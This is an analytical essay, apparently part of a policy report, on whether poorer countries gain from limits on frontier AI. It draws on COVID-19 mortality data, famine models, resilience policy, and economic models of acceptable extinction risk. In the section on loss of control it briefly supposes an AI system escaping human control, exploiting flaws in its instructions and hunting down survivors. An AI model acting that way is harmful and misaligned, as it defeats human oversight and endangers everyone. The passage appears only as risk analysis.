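COVID-19 is the closest thing to a test of the exposure premise, because the same virus reached nearly every country within months. *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey et al., 2022) combined antibody surveys from those countries with death records. At any given age, infected people there were about twice as likely to die as those in high-income countries. Older people in most places had caught the virus about as often as younger people, which suggests that families and governments could do little to shield them. *Agreement between seroprevalence- and model-based estimates of COVID-19 burden* (2026) reports that richer countries shielded older people better.

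Yet because their populations were younger, developing countries had an overall death rate of about 0.5 percent among people infected with COVID-19, much the same as rich countries. *Estimating the COVID-19 infection fatality ratio accounting for seroreversion using statistical modelling* calculates from first-wave data that age structure alone would produce a death rate of 0.24 percent in an average low-income country and 1.1 percent in a high-income one. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) also took account of sex and existing illnesses, and predicted rates from 0.11 percent in western sub-Saharan Africa to 1.07 percent in the rich countries of the Asia-Pacific. They warned that the low figures were minimums because the data came from countries with advanced hospitals, and Levin and colleagues' surveys suggest that the warning was right.

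Death rates among the infected leave out people who died because a hospital was full or a clinic had closed. Excess deaths, the number above that expected in normal times, include them. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimate 14.83 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, 2.7 times the reported number of COVID-19 deaths. More than half were in lower-middle-income countries, with an estimated 4.74 million in India alone (range 3.31 to 6.45 million). Deaths were almost double the expected level in Peru, and exceeded it by 22 percent in the Americas and in the WHO's South-East Asia region, 17 percent in Europe and 8 percent in Africa.

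Middle-income countries seem to have had the highest death rates from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pools studies of 79 countries, gives about 150 excess deaths per 100,000 people in upper-middle-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income countries and 76 in high-income ones. A likely reason is that many middle-income countries have enough old people for the virus to be very dangerous but lack the hospitals to treat them.

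The low African figures may partly reflect missing data. Msemburi and colleagues had monthly death records for only 6 of the 47 countries in the WHO's African region. The pooled estimate for Africa in *Global Excess Mortality* ranges from 42 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected to 113 more, which is too wide to establish that the continent's excess mortality was low. *Excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in low-and lower-middle-income countries* (Gmanyami, Quentin and colleagues, 2024), a review of evidence from poorer countries, includes studies that estimated deaths from funeral counts, obituaries and images of burial grounds.

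Countries with similar incomes or geography also had very different results. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* reports that landlocked Lesotho had 447 excess deaths per 100,000 people over the two years, about five times the rate of the high-income countries, while Mongolia, also landlocked, had fewer deaths than past trends predicted. Jehn and colleagues cite evidence that more democratic island states kept the virus out more effectively, and that elsewhere countries with less income inequality had fewer excess deaths. Infections were not always less deadly in richer places. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) reports that infected people under 65 were more likely to die in New York City than in most of the other places compared, which included Mexico and Brazil.

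The clearest disadvantage of poorer countries was the wait for Covid vaccines. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020. COVAX, the international scheme for distributing vaccines, made its first delivery, to Ghana, in late February 2021. A month later India, whose largest manufacturer was supposed to supply much of the scheme, held back exports as its own epidemic worsened. At the start of 2022 about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three in four in high-income countries. Many people died because of the delay, since 10.4 million of the 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 occurred in the second year. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines would have saved about 45 percent more lives in low-income countries if each country had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 percent of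 its people by the end of 2021.

Unlike COVID-19, an engineered pandemic might not spare the young. The 1918 influenza killed many healthy young adults. If a new pathogen were about equally deadly at every age, poorer countries would lose the advantage of a younger population but still have weaker hospitals, less effective shielding and a longer wait for vaccines. Their death rate among the infected could then be well above that of rich countries, perhaps twice as high if the COVID-19 pattern held.

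### The case that poorer countries would fare better

Besides youth, another possible advantage is that many poorer countries depend less on digital systems. A long failure of power and data networks would be new to most people in North America, which has about one blackout a year. Sub-Saharan African countries average 87, according to an essay on open AI models from Brookings, an American think tank. Many shops and offices there own generators, and people are used to doing without power. But this experience helps only with short interruptions, and a clinic that already struggles to keep vaccines cold has little margin if an attack also disrupts its fuel supply.

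Subsistence farmers might keep eating when supermarkets are empty, because they grow most of their own food. Industrial farms need diesel, fertilizer and spare parts, which would run short if electricity and industry failed worldwide. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, which estimates harvests after such a collapse, assumes that people could make and distribute hand tools and animal-drawn tools. Its estimated losses would be higher without them. Many small farmers in Africa and South Asia already have these tools. Cities in their countries would still need food, however, and a country with little industry has fewer other ways to produce it. Jehn and colleagues note, for example, that paper mills and breweries could be converted to make food.

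Location can also protect a country. In the famine model by Lili Xia and colleagues, the cooling from smaller wars does most damage to farming far from the equator. In one scenario, a war between India and Pakistan puts 27 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and food production in calories falls by 30 to 86 percent in China, Russia, the United States, France, Britain and North Korea. It falls by less than 10 percent in India and Pakistan, not counting the destruction from the bombs themselves. Many late-developing countries are in the tropics, so their harvests would be among the less affected.

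In the largest war the advantage mostly disappears. With 150 million tonnes of soot, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people by the end of the second year. Australia is the main exception, because about half of its calories would come from wheat, which still grows there in the model. These results assume that all international food trade stops and that countries keep feeding some of their grain to animals. If people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. A country's losses therefore depend heavily on whether other countries would sell it food, and a poor importer would be in a weak position to bid for it.

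The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have looked for islands where a functioning society could survive a global catastrophe. In 2020 they ranked island refuges from an extreme pandemic and put Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. In a later study of nuclear winter, they added the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu to these three as the most promising places. Both additions are late-developing countries, and they made the list mainly because they could grow enough food for their small populations.

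Even the best refuges would need preparation. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* estimates that New Zealand's existing frost-resistant crops would supply only 29 percent of its people's dietary energy in a severe nuclear winter. Growing wheat and carrots on about 38 percent of its cropland would provide an acceptable minimum diet, if farmers had the seed and fuel to switch in time. *No Place to Hide?*, which Boyd also co-wrote, concludes that no country is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia does best across the widest range, but it would still need trade and cooperation with other countries. The review's results are illustrative and not a firm ranking, because they are partly based on how often countries appear in the literature.

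### Whether these advantages apply to loss of control

Jehn and colleagues studied nuclear war, asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics, cyberattacks, and damage to electrical systems from solar storms and high-altitude nuclear explosions. They did not study loss of control of AI, so their findings may not apply to it.

They are still relevant if an AI system causes harm through a listed hazard. If a system that people had lost control of released a virus or shut down power grids, then hospitals, generators and local food would matter in the same way as if a person had done it.

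Remoteness may protect people less in the extinction scenario. It helps against viruses and smoke because they do not seek out places they have missed, but a hostile AI system could. Food stores in Vanuatu would help people survive a few bad harvests, but they would be of little use against a capable opponent that was still active after ten years.

Ireri and colleagues reach a related conclusion about causes, that AI could not come to have harmful goals in some way peculiar to Africa. Developers use the same mathematical methods and the same kinds of model everywhere, so a model that learned to exploit a flaw in its instructions could do so in Lagos or in London. Conditions in Africa might still expose a hidden failure, for instance when people use a language that was rare in the training data, and strained public health services could make the consequences worse.

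The COVID-19 and nuclear-winter studies, the best evidence on how poorer countries fare, therefore tell us almost nothing about full loss of control.

### Relying on resilience instead of limits

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to rely on resilience has become a serious alternative to limits on frontier AI. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues set out a broader version in a 2024 paper on how societies could adapt to advanced AI. They group measures by whether they help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage afterward. They support adaptation partly because controls on who develops AI block useful applications and become harder to enforce as the number of developers grows.

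Building resilience is an attractive policy for a late-developing country. Better clinics in Malawi would save people from cholera and malaria even if no AI catastrophe happened, a side benefit that a cap on training lacks. Malawi's government could choose its own priorities without submitting to a council of great powers. Resilience would also help against models that people have already downloaded, which a new cap could not recall.

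A simple change to the earlier arithmetic shows how resilience affects the value of a limit. Let *r* be the share of its loss that a country could prevent by its own preparations. The limit is then worth

Δp × (1 − *r*) × L.

In the earlier example, the limits were worth a tenth of a year's income. If the country could prevent half the loss itself, they would be worth a twentieth. If the catastrophe were extinction, *r* would be close to zero and the limits would keep their full value.

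The main objection is that *r* is low where people most need it to be high, because defenses reach poor countries last. How true this is depends on the defense. Software patches, like those for PHP, can reach every country on the same day, but most other defenses, such as vaccines, need factories, trained staff or institutions that take decades to build. A poor country could buy some defenses from abroad, but it would be paying companies in the leading countries to protect it from a danger that other companies there had helped to create.

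Access to defensive AI may also be unequal. The Brookings essay points out that developers decide who can use their models, and quotes an African safety researcher who met with skepticism when he asked for access. In a survey of African data scientists, 95 percent worked on ordinary laptops or free cloud services. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the files of the most advanced models, with an exception for 18 allies, none of them African. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but another government could introduce a similar one.

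Most plans for resilience require strengthening the state, which has its own dangers. Tombe and Kilungu argue in *Priorities for Africa* that global rules on AI are necessary but will not work without strong national institutions. They also describe how networks of pro-government accounts used AI-generated images to discredit demonstrators during Kenya's 2024 tax protests. A government with better tools for detecting AI attacks could use them to watch its critics.

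If defenses reach some countries late, those countries may have reason to complain that limits on AI are too weak. The ladder-pulling objection assumes instead that strict limits harm them. Suppose an American company releases a model because American hospitals and banks could cope with its misuse. The same misuse could harm people in Malawi, but the company did not consider whether hospitals and banks there could cope. A rule that seems strict enough for the United States may therefore be too weak for Malawi.

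Limits and resilience complement each other in practice. A limit that delayed a dangerous capability by five years would give poorer countries time to prepare, but the delay would be worth much less to them if nobody paid for preparations such as clinics. If AI progress is slow, preparation alone might be enough for every risk short of loss of control. At the pace of 2026, countries that need decades to build institutions would probably not be ready.

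### Which countries gain most from prevention

Countries with weak hospitals, long land borders and no vaccine industry, such as Malawi, would gain the most from preventing an engineered pandemic. If the disease were most dangerous to the old, as COVID-19 was, aging middle-income countries such as Peru might gain more than the youngest and poorest ones. India has better defenses than most late-developing countries because it makes vaccines on a huge scale, but its COVID-19 losses in 2021 show that the capacity to make vaccines is not enough to protect a population.

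The countries most at risk from cyberattacks are probably those that have moved payments and public services online faster than they have trained people to secure them. Kenya may be more vulnerable than a poorer country that still uses cash or a richer one with large security teams. But prevention has to target the misuse of AI, because limits that also slowed the discovery and repair of security flaws could leave such countries worse off.

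Countries that import much of their food and can't outbid others for it, such as Egypt, gain most from preventing a war between great powers. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have less at stake in the famine such a war would cause, though they would lose fuel, medicine and trade.

These differences disappear if the catastrophe is extinction. Late-developing countries have as much reason as any others to want extinction prevented, but being poor does not give them more reason.

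## Weighing remote risks against development gains

The weighing premise compares the value of a lower risk with C, the loss that a frontier limit would cause a country. C is easier to estimate. For a country that uses AI without building it, C depends on how much more useful better models would be than existing ones.

### What a user of AI would lose

The draft treaty would let people keep using the AI they have, and experiments in Africa suggest that this AI can do a lot of good. In 2024 the World Bank tested a six-week after-school program in Benin City, Nigeria, in which students worked with a tutor based on GPT-4. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with other students, more than most education projects in poor countries achieve. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13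 percent fewer treatment errors than those without one, according to a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda. An AI business adviser on WhatsApp, however, made no difference on average to Kenyan entrepreneurs, because it helped those who were already doing well and harmed those who were doing badly.

A training cap would not stop a school in Malawi from copying the Nigerian program. A shortage of electricity, devices or supervisors would hold the school back with or without a treaty. The school might pay more for the AI tutor, though, because the treaty's curbs on algorithm research would slow the fall in prices.

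The larger loss is whatever more capable models would have added. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) compares what AI is good at with three explanations of why poor countries stay poor. The first is geography, meaning tropical disease, heat, poor soils and distance from the sea. AI looks most useful here. It could speed up research on neglected tropical diseases, which cause about 12 percent of the global disease burden but attract less than 1 percent of research spending. The second is bad government. AI can help a tax office that wants to collect from the powerful, but it also makes it cheaper for a ruler to watch opponents. The third is trade, where AI may do more harm than good.

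Rethink Priorities concludes that AI may mostly ease problems that are not the main obstacle to growth. Its example is M-Pesa, the Kenyan system for sending money by phone, which reduced poverty and helped households through bad times. The evidence that it made the economy more productive is much weaker. New medicines could follow the same pattern, because someone still has to deliver them.

This argument lowers C, but it has two limitations. A medicine that saves a child is worth having even if national income stays the same. The essay also sets aside superintelligence, which frontier limits are mainly meant to stop. An AI system that could run a clinic with little human help might supply the skilled labor that poor countries lack.

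Estimates of the total economic gain also differ widely. Rethink Priorities cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 expected AI to raise productivity by 0.71 to 1.1 percent over a decade, while optimists projected 7 percent or more. AI has advanced much since then, so his estimate may be out of date. Still, a late-developing country would lose only the part of the gain that depends on new models and would have reached its people.

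### If advanced AI closed off export-led growth

For some countries C could be negative, in which case a limit would benefit them even without counting the risk of catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) argues that advanced AI would take away the route by which South Korea and others became rich. South Korea's income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020. The country began by exporting textiles, which its workers could make much more cheaply than workers in rich countries, then moved on to heavy industry and electronics as people learned new skills.

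The route depends on cheap labor, which automation in rich countries would make less valuable, as Abungu and colleagues also warned. Services could be even easier to automate. Kenya hopes to create a million jobs in five years in call centers, data processing and similar work, much of which AI can already do. AI Frontiers reports predictions that Bangladesh could lose as much as 60 percent of its garment jobs in 15 years and that India could lose perhaps half a million outsourced office jobs in three years.

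These are forecasts, and the article concedes that there is little direct evidence so far of AI's effect on manufacturing. Before the current wave of AI, factories were already employing fewer people and poor countries were losing industry early in their development. A limit on frontier AI would leave today's chatbots in call centers and today's robots in factories. At best it would slow further automation and give Bangladesh and Kenya time to move into other work.

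The effects would also differ among exporters. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sells cobalt, and demand for it could fall if fewer data centers and power supplies were built. Rethink Priorities warns that such demand often enriches armed groups and corrupt officials, so the government might lose more than ordinary people would.

A country that would lose its export industries to advanced AI has a good reason to support frontier limits, but that reason is about trade. It would apply even if AI could never cause a catastrophe, so it strengthens the case for limits without supporting the claim that shared exposure justifies them.

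### Jones's rule for when to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built a simple model for weighing the gains from advanced AI against the risk of death. Using a powerful AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g each year, but each year of use also carries a probability δ that everyone dies. People must decide how long to use it.

The answer depends on utility, u(c), which measures how good a year of life is for someone with consumption c, taking death as zero. Marginal utility, u′(c), is what a little more consumption adds. From these Jones gets the value of a year of life, measured in years of the person's own consumption:

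v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

In the United States, policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

One more year of AI adds g to consumption in every later year and puts every later year at risk with probability δ. The gain is worth g years of consumption and the expected loss is worth δ × v. People should therefore continue as long as δ × v is less than g, and stop when

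v(c) = g / δ.

The size of the population cancels out because everyone receives the gain and bears the risk. Impatience also cancels out, because the model treats growth and risk as happening at once and applying to the same future years.

In this model, people become more cautious as they get richer, because an extra dollar adds less to their utility and they have better lives to lose. How quickly this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is the rate at which marginal utility falls as consumption rises. With a curvature of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With a curvature of 2 or more, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

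Jones's example sets growth at 10 percent a year and extinction risk at 1 percent a year, so people should stop using the AI when v reaches g/δ, which is 10. With log utility, they would use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, after accepting a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, they should never start, whatever the curvature, because g/δ would be 5 and v is already 6.

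Jones made up these yearly risks to illustrate the model. A second version replaces them with a one-time risk of extinction that people accept in return for AI. In this version, consumption without AI grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk people should accept, according to Jones's calculations.

| What AI brings | Curvature about 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
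|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If utility has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger one, because the gain and the possible loss are then both years of life. Cautious and bold readers of the model therefore disagree mostly about how much AI would improve medicine. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that the gains may or may not justify the risk. In their analysis, a rational person would spend heavily to reduce extinction risk, and in some cases would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

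Both versions of Jones's model compare using AI with giving it up, but many proposed limits are delays. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow a pause during which AI becomes safer. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best in certain cases.

### Safety as something richer societies buy

Jones adds that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption means so much to them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a related point: "Safety is a luxury." In the paper's model, technology sets how much a society could consume, and a planner decides how much of that to give up for safety. A poor society adopts dangerous technologies because it badly needs the consumption. As it gets richer, it gives up more consumption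 for safety, so the yearly risk of catastrophe first rises and then falls.

Critics of frontier limits could use this model in two ways. First, if safety is a luxury, rich countries will want stricter limits than poor countries would choose for themselves, just as they often want stricter pollution rules. This gives the ladder-pulling objection an economic basis even if rich countries act in good faith. Second, in the model, faster growth can make humanity safer in the long run by shortening the dangerous middle period. In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high.

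This second use does not apply easily to frontier AI. The result is about speeding up technology in general, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that it could be better to support vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens. A limit on frontier AI is selective in the same way. They also find that the effect of speed is ambiguous when the danger comes from developing a technology, as it would if the first superintelligent system escaped control. Their planner chooses for all of humanity, so the model leaves out the conflict between a rich country that wants more safety and a poor one that wants more growth.

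Whether safety is a luxury is partly an empirical question. Economists measure what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying and convert it into the "value of a statistical life." If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by one in 10,000, together they pay $10 million for one fewer expected death. The income elasticity of this value is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1, rich and poor people would give up the same share of their income for the same safety. If it is above 1, the share rises with income, which is what economists mean by a luxury.

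Most estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life in poorer countries are at or just above 1. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe, 2019) reports that recent reviews recommend 1.0 to 1.2 for these countries. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) also estimates an elasticity just above 1 outside the United States. Its average values of a statistical life range from $107,000 in low-income countries to $6.4 million in high-income ones. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by WHO staff, uses 1.0 in its main estimates.

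The evidence for the poorest countries is thin. Robinson and colleagues found only 26 studies for 172 low- and middle-income countries, so analysts mostly start from American figures and adjust them for income. The result depends heavily on the income elasticity they use. *Economic evaluation of an early childhood development center–based agriculture and nutrition intervention*, a study of a program in Malawi, puts the value of a statistical life there at $195,200 with an elasticity of 1.0 and $28,751 with an elasticity of 1.5, both adjusted for local prices.

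*The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* makes clear that these figures measure willingness to pay, which depends on how much money people have, and not the moral worth of a life. They do not imply that a Malawian's life matters less than an American's, and it would be a misuse to add them up across countries and conclude that the world should care less about deaths in Malawi. Their narrower use is to compare what one country's people would give up for safety with what a limit would cost those same people.

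Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compared the benefit of reducing that risk with the cost for the United States. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income. In the main example, AI poses a 1 percent extinction risk over ten years, and spending can remove up to half of it. Americans should then spend 15.8 percent of national income a year on reducing the risk, even if they care nothing for future generations. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent. In about a third of them, it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or too hard to reduce.

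For a country with a tenth of US income, Jones's equation gives the same 15.8 percent if the elasticity is 1.0, but about 3 percent if it is 1.5. Even 3 percent of income is a lot for a poor government to give up. The calculation also assumes that everyone pays together, and a country that paid alone would buy much less safety.

### A worked example with a rich and a poor country

Poverty is only one of the things that determine how much risk a country should accept. The size of its gain from AI matters too, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose the utility of a year of life is

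u = 6 + ln c,

with c set at 1 for a rich country. This is log utility, and it makes a year of life in the rich country worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's figures for the United States.

AI offers the rich country a lasting gain of 50 percent in consumption. Its utility would rise from 6 to 6 + ln 1.5, or 6.41. The largest extinction risk it should accept, δ, solves

(1 − δ) × 6.41 = 6,

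which gives 6.3 percent.

A country with a tenth of that consumption starts with a utility of 6 + ln 0.1, or 3.70. The same 50 percent gain would raise it to 4.10, and the country should accept a risk of up to 9.9 percent. With equal gains, then, the poorer country should accept more risk than the rich one, as Jones predicts. But if the companies that own the AI keep most of the profits and the poorer country gains only 10 percent, its utility would rise to 3.79, and it should accept a risk of no more than 2.5 percent. It would have to gain about 28 percent to accept as much risk as the rich country.

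In this example, a country's share of the gains matters more than how poor it is. Even a country that badly needs growth can have good reason to refuse a risk if most of the gains go to others. Dividing the gains is also a question of fairness, but the size of a country's share already affects whether taking the risk is in its own interest.

The pattern hardly changes with curvature 2 instead of log utility, which might seem a biased choice because it gives the highest acceptable risks in Jones's model. If a year of life is still worth 6 years of consumption in the rich country and 3.7 in the poor one, the acceptable risks are 5.3 percent for the rich country, 8.3 percent for the poor country with a 50 percent gain, and 2.4 percent for the poor country with a 10 percent gain. This is a fairer test than combining curvature 2 with Jones's American numbers, which gives absurd results for poor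 countries. Utility would then be 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to the US level. That is negative for anyone with less than a seventh of US consumption, about $5,700 a year, which would imply that most people in Malawi would be better off dead.

The income elasticity matters more. The values of 6 and 3.7 correspond to an elasticity of about 1.2, at the upper end of the range that Robinson and colleagues report. With an elasticity of 1.0, a year of life would be worth six years of consumption in both countries, and poverty alone would not change the acceptable risk. With an elasticity of 1.5, it would be worth only 1.9 years in the poor country. For a 1 percent gain in consumption, the poor country should then accept a risk of about 0.5 percent, compared with 0.17 percent for the rich country.

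The same arithmetic shows how much extinction risk a limit would have to remove to justify the gain it denies. If it permanently denied the poor country a 1.1 percent gain, Acemoglu's upper figure, it would have to remove at least 0.3 percentage points of risk. For a 7 percent gain, it would have to remove at least 1.8 points. If the risk is 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' median, a limit that removed all of it would justify losing the smaller gain but not the larger. Justifying the larger loss would require a risk closer to the AI specialists' 3 percent.

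A temporary limit is easier to justify than a permanent one. Suppose it delays a 10 percent gain by ten years, and each year counts for 1 percent less than the one before. The limit then needs to remove only about a quarter of a percentage point of risk, compared with 2.5 points if the country lost the gain forever.

### Bostrom on timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and aging, so he compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live another 1,400 years on average, rather than 40. If superintelligence made that possible, launching it would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone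 was below 97 percent.

That figure comes from a deliberately simple model and depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety improves over time, and the best choice is usually a delay of months or a few years. It is often best in these models to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause before its full release, because researchers could learn most from the finished system. This approach would be compatible with a rule against early release, but not with a long cap on training.

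Bostrom also argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Although people in poor countries are younger, he thinks they have fewer years left on average because they die earlier.

This is a serious challenge to the weighing premise, but it depends on treatments reaching the poor. Rich countries began using effective HIV drugs in 1996. At the end of 2003, about 400,000 of the some six million people who needed them in low- and middle-income countries were taking them. If AI gave people in rich countries another 20 years of life and people in Malawi another two, Malawians should accept an extinction risk of about 5 percent, not 33 percent. But if the treatments added centuries, Malawians would gain enormously even from a slow rollout. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more,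 but does not pursue the question in the paper.

Others reject the approach itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom counts only people alive today. The case for speed would be much weaker if he also counted the people who would never be born because of extinction.

### Impatience and growth-based discounting

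A government may accept this arithmetic and still put roads and clinics first because the danger lies in the future. Economists use "impatience" to mean caring less about a benefit or loss just because it comes later. Frank Ramsey, who founded this part of economics, called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928. People are entitled to some impatience about their own lives, but it is harder to defend in a government, whose younger citizens will be alive when the loss comes. A minister who ignores a danger because it falls after the next election is putting re-election ahead of those citizens' interests.

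Discounting the future also gives little reason to dismiss a risk that falls within ten years. At a rate of 1 percent a year, a loss in ten years counts for 91 percent of a loss today, and at 3 percent it counts for 74 percent. If the danger comes early and the benefits of AI last for centuries, discounting reduces the benefits more than the danger, which is why it favors a later launch in Bostrom's model when AI only makes lives longer. If AI also makes each year much better, the effect can reverse, because people who discount the future want the better years to start soon.

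Growth gives another reason to discount. If people will be richer in the future, an extra dollar will help them less than it helps people now. Ramsey's rule combines this with impatience:

discount rate = impatience + curvature × growth of consumption per person.

With an impatience of 1 percent and a curvature of 1, a country whose economy grows 6 percent a year per person, close to India's recent pace, should use a discount rate of 7 percent, and a country growing at 1 percent should use 2 percent. A loss of $100 in ten years then counts as $51 in the fast-growing country and $82 in the slow-growing one. The same loss in fifty years counts as $3 and $37. With a curvature of 2, the rates are 13 and 3 percent, and the loss in ten years counts as $29 and $74.

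Fast growth, rather than poverty, therefore justifies a high discount rate. Malawi is much poorer than India, but its income per person has barely grown in recent years, so it has little reason under Ramsey's rule to discount future losses.

Discounting future losses on the assumption that people will be richer is reasonable for ordinary financial losses, such as the cost of repairing a port. It becomes doubtful for a catastrophe, which could leave them poorer. If the disaster halved their consumption, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them as before, assuming log utility. A country that expects to grow should discount the cost of a small cyberattack, but it should not apply the same rate to food for the survivors of a famine.

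Applying the growth part of Ramsey's rule to lives is a mistake, because a year of life, unlike a dollar, does not mean less to a richer person. A year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) in money. As people get richer, u′(c) falls, which raises this value at exactly the rate at which the growth part of the rule reduces it. The two effects cancel, leaving u(c), the utility of the year itself, discounted only for impatience. Pega and colleagues also project that the value of life will rise, with the world average value of a statistical life going from $3.76 million in 2024 to $9.77 million in 2100, again adjusted for local prices. An analyst who discounted future deaths for growth but kept today's value of life would make those deaths look far less important than they are.

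### Present deaths and small probabilities

The best reason a poor country could have for refusing a costly limit on AI is that growth would prevent deaths now. A government that wants to save children this year is weighing their lives against the lives a catastrophe might take, and it doesn't have to be impatient or discount the future to do so.

Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated in 1996 that a 10 percent rise in income lowers child mortality by about 2 to 4 percent in the long run. In a country of 100 million people where 200,000 children die each year, such a rise would save 4,000 to 8,000 children a year, or 40,000 to 80,000 over ten years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save one million people in that country in expectation. Counting only lives, a ten-year limit on AI that cost the country 10 percent of its income would have to lower the risk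 by 0.04 to 0.08 percentage points to break even.

A frontier limit could do more harm if it delayed new medicines. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, nearly all of them in Africa. If a limit delayed the end of malaria by five years, the extra deaths would equal about 0.2 percent of Africa's population, so the limit would have to lower extinction risk by at least 0.2 percentage points to save as many African lives. Counting years of life would raise that threshold somewhat, because most of the victims are small children. But bed nets, drugs and two vaccines could already prevent many of these deaths if the most affected countries had enough money and health workers to deliver them. The harm from a frontier limit therefore includes only the deaths that can't be prevented without a new discovery.

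This concern is just as strong if the catastrophe would come within ten years, since the children would die in the same decade. But neither figure outweighs a full percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction. Present deaths would outweigh the reduction if limits lowered the risk only slightly, or if advanced AI would prevent far more deaths than malaria causes.

The last reason for putting AI risk aside is that its probability is small, but treating a small chance as no chance is an error when the loss would be very large. People often make this error, as when families on a flood plain go without insurance. A country that counts a 1 percent chance of losing everything as zero would have to count the next such chance as zero too, and if it ignored ten independent ones, its total risk would be almost 10 percent.

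Some philosophers defend ignoring probabilities below a certain threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set it at one in 10,000, roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which such a man does not worry about. Even the superforecasters' estimate for AI is almost forty times higher. Ignoring the risk is harder to excuse when the time horizon is short, because the people who ignore it are the ones who would bear it.

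A government that distrusts the warnings may still judge the probability of catastrophe to be lower than others do, and new evidence could change its estimate. But if it treated a small probability as zero, it would not respond to evidence that the risk had doubled from 1 percent to 2 percent.

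## What people in late-developing countries say about the risk

Economic models can help estimate how much risk a country should accept, but they cannot determine the country's own priorities, which are what the weighing premise is about. Evidence of those priorities comes from public surveys, government statements and documents, and researchers and commentators. These sources do not always agree.

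### Surveys of the public

The best recent guide to ordinary people's views is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Pew, an American polling organization, surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries in early 2025, plus a separate sample in the United States. It interviewed people face to face in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and a few other countries, so the samples could include people who are never online.

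Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34 percent were mainly concerned, 42 percent felt both equally and 16 percent were mainly excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*. Late-developing countries were near both ends of the range of concern. About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, much like Americans. In India the figure was 19 percent, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

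The Indian figure may reflect unfamiliarity with AI more than confidence. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports from the same survey that only 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France.

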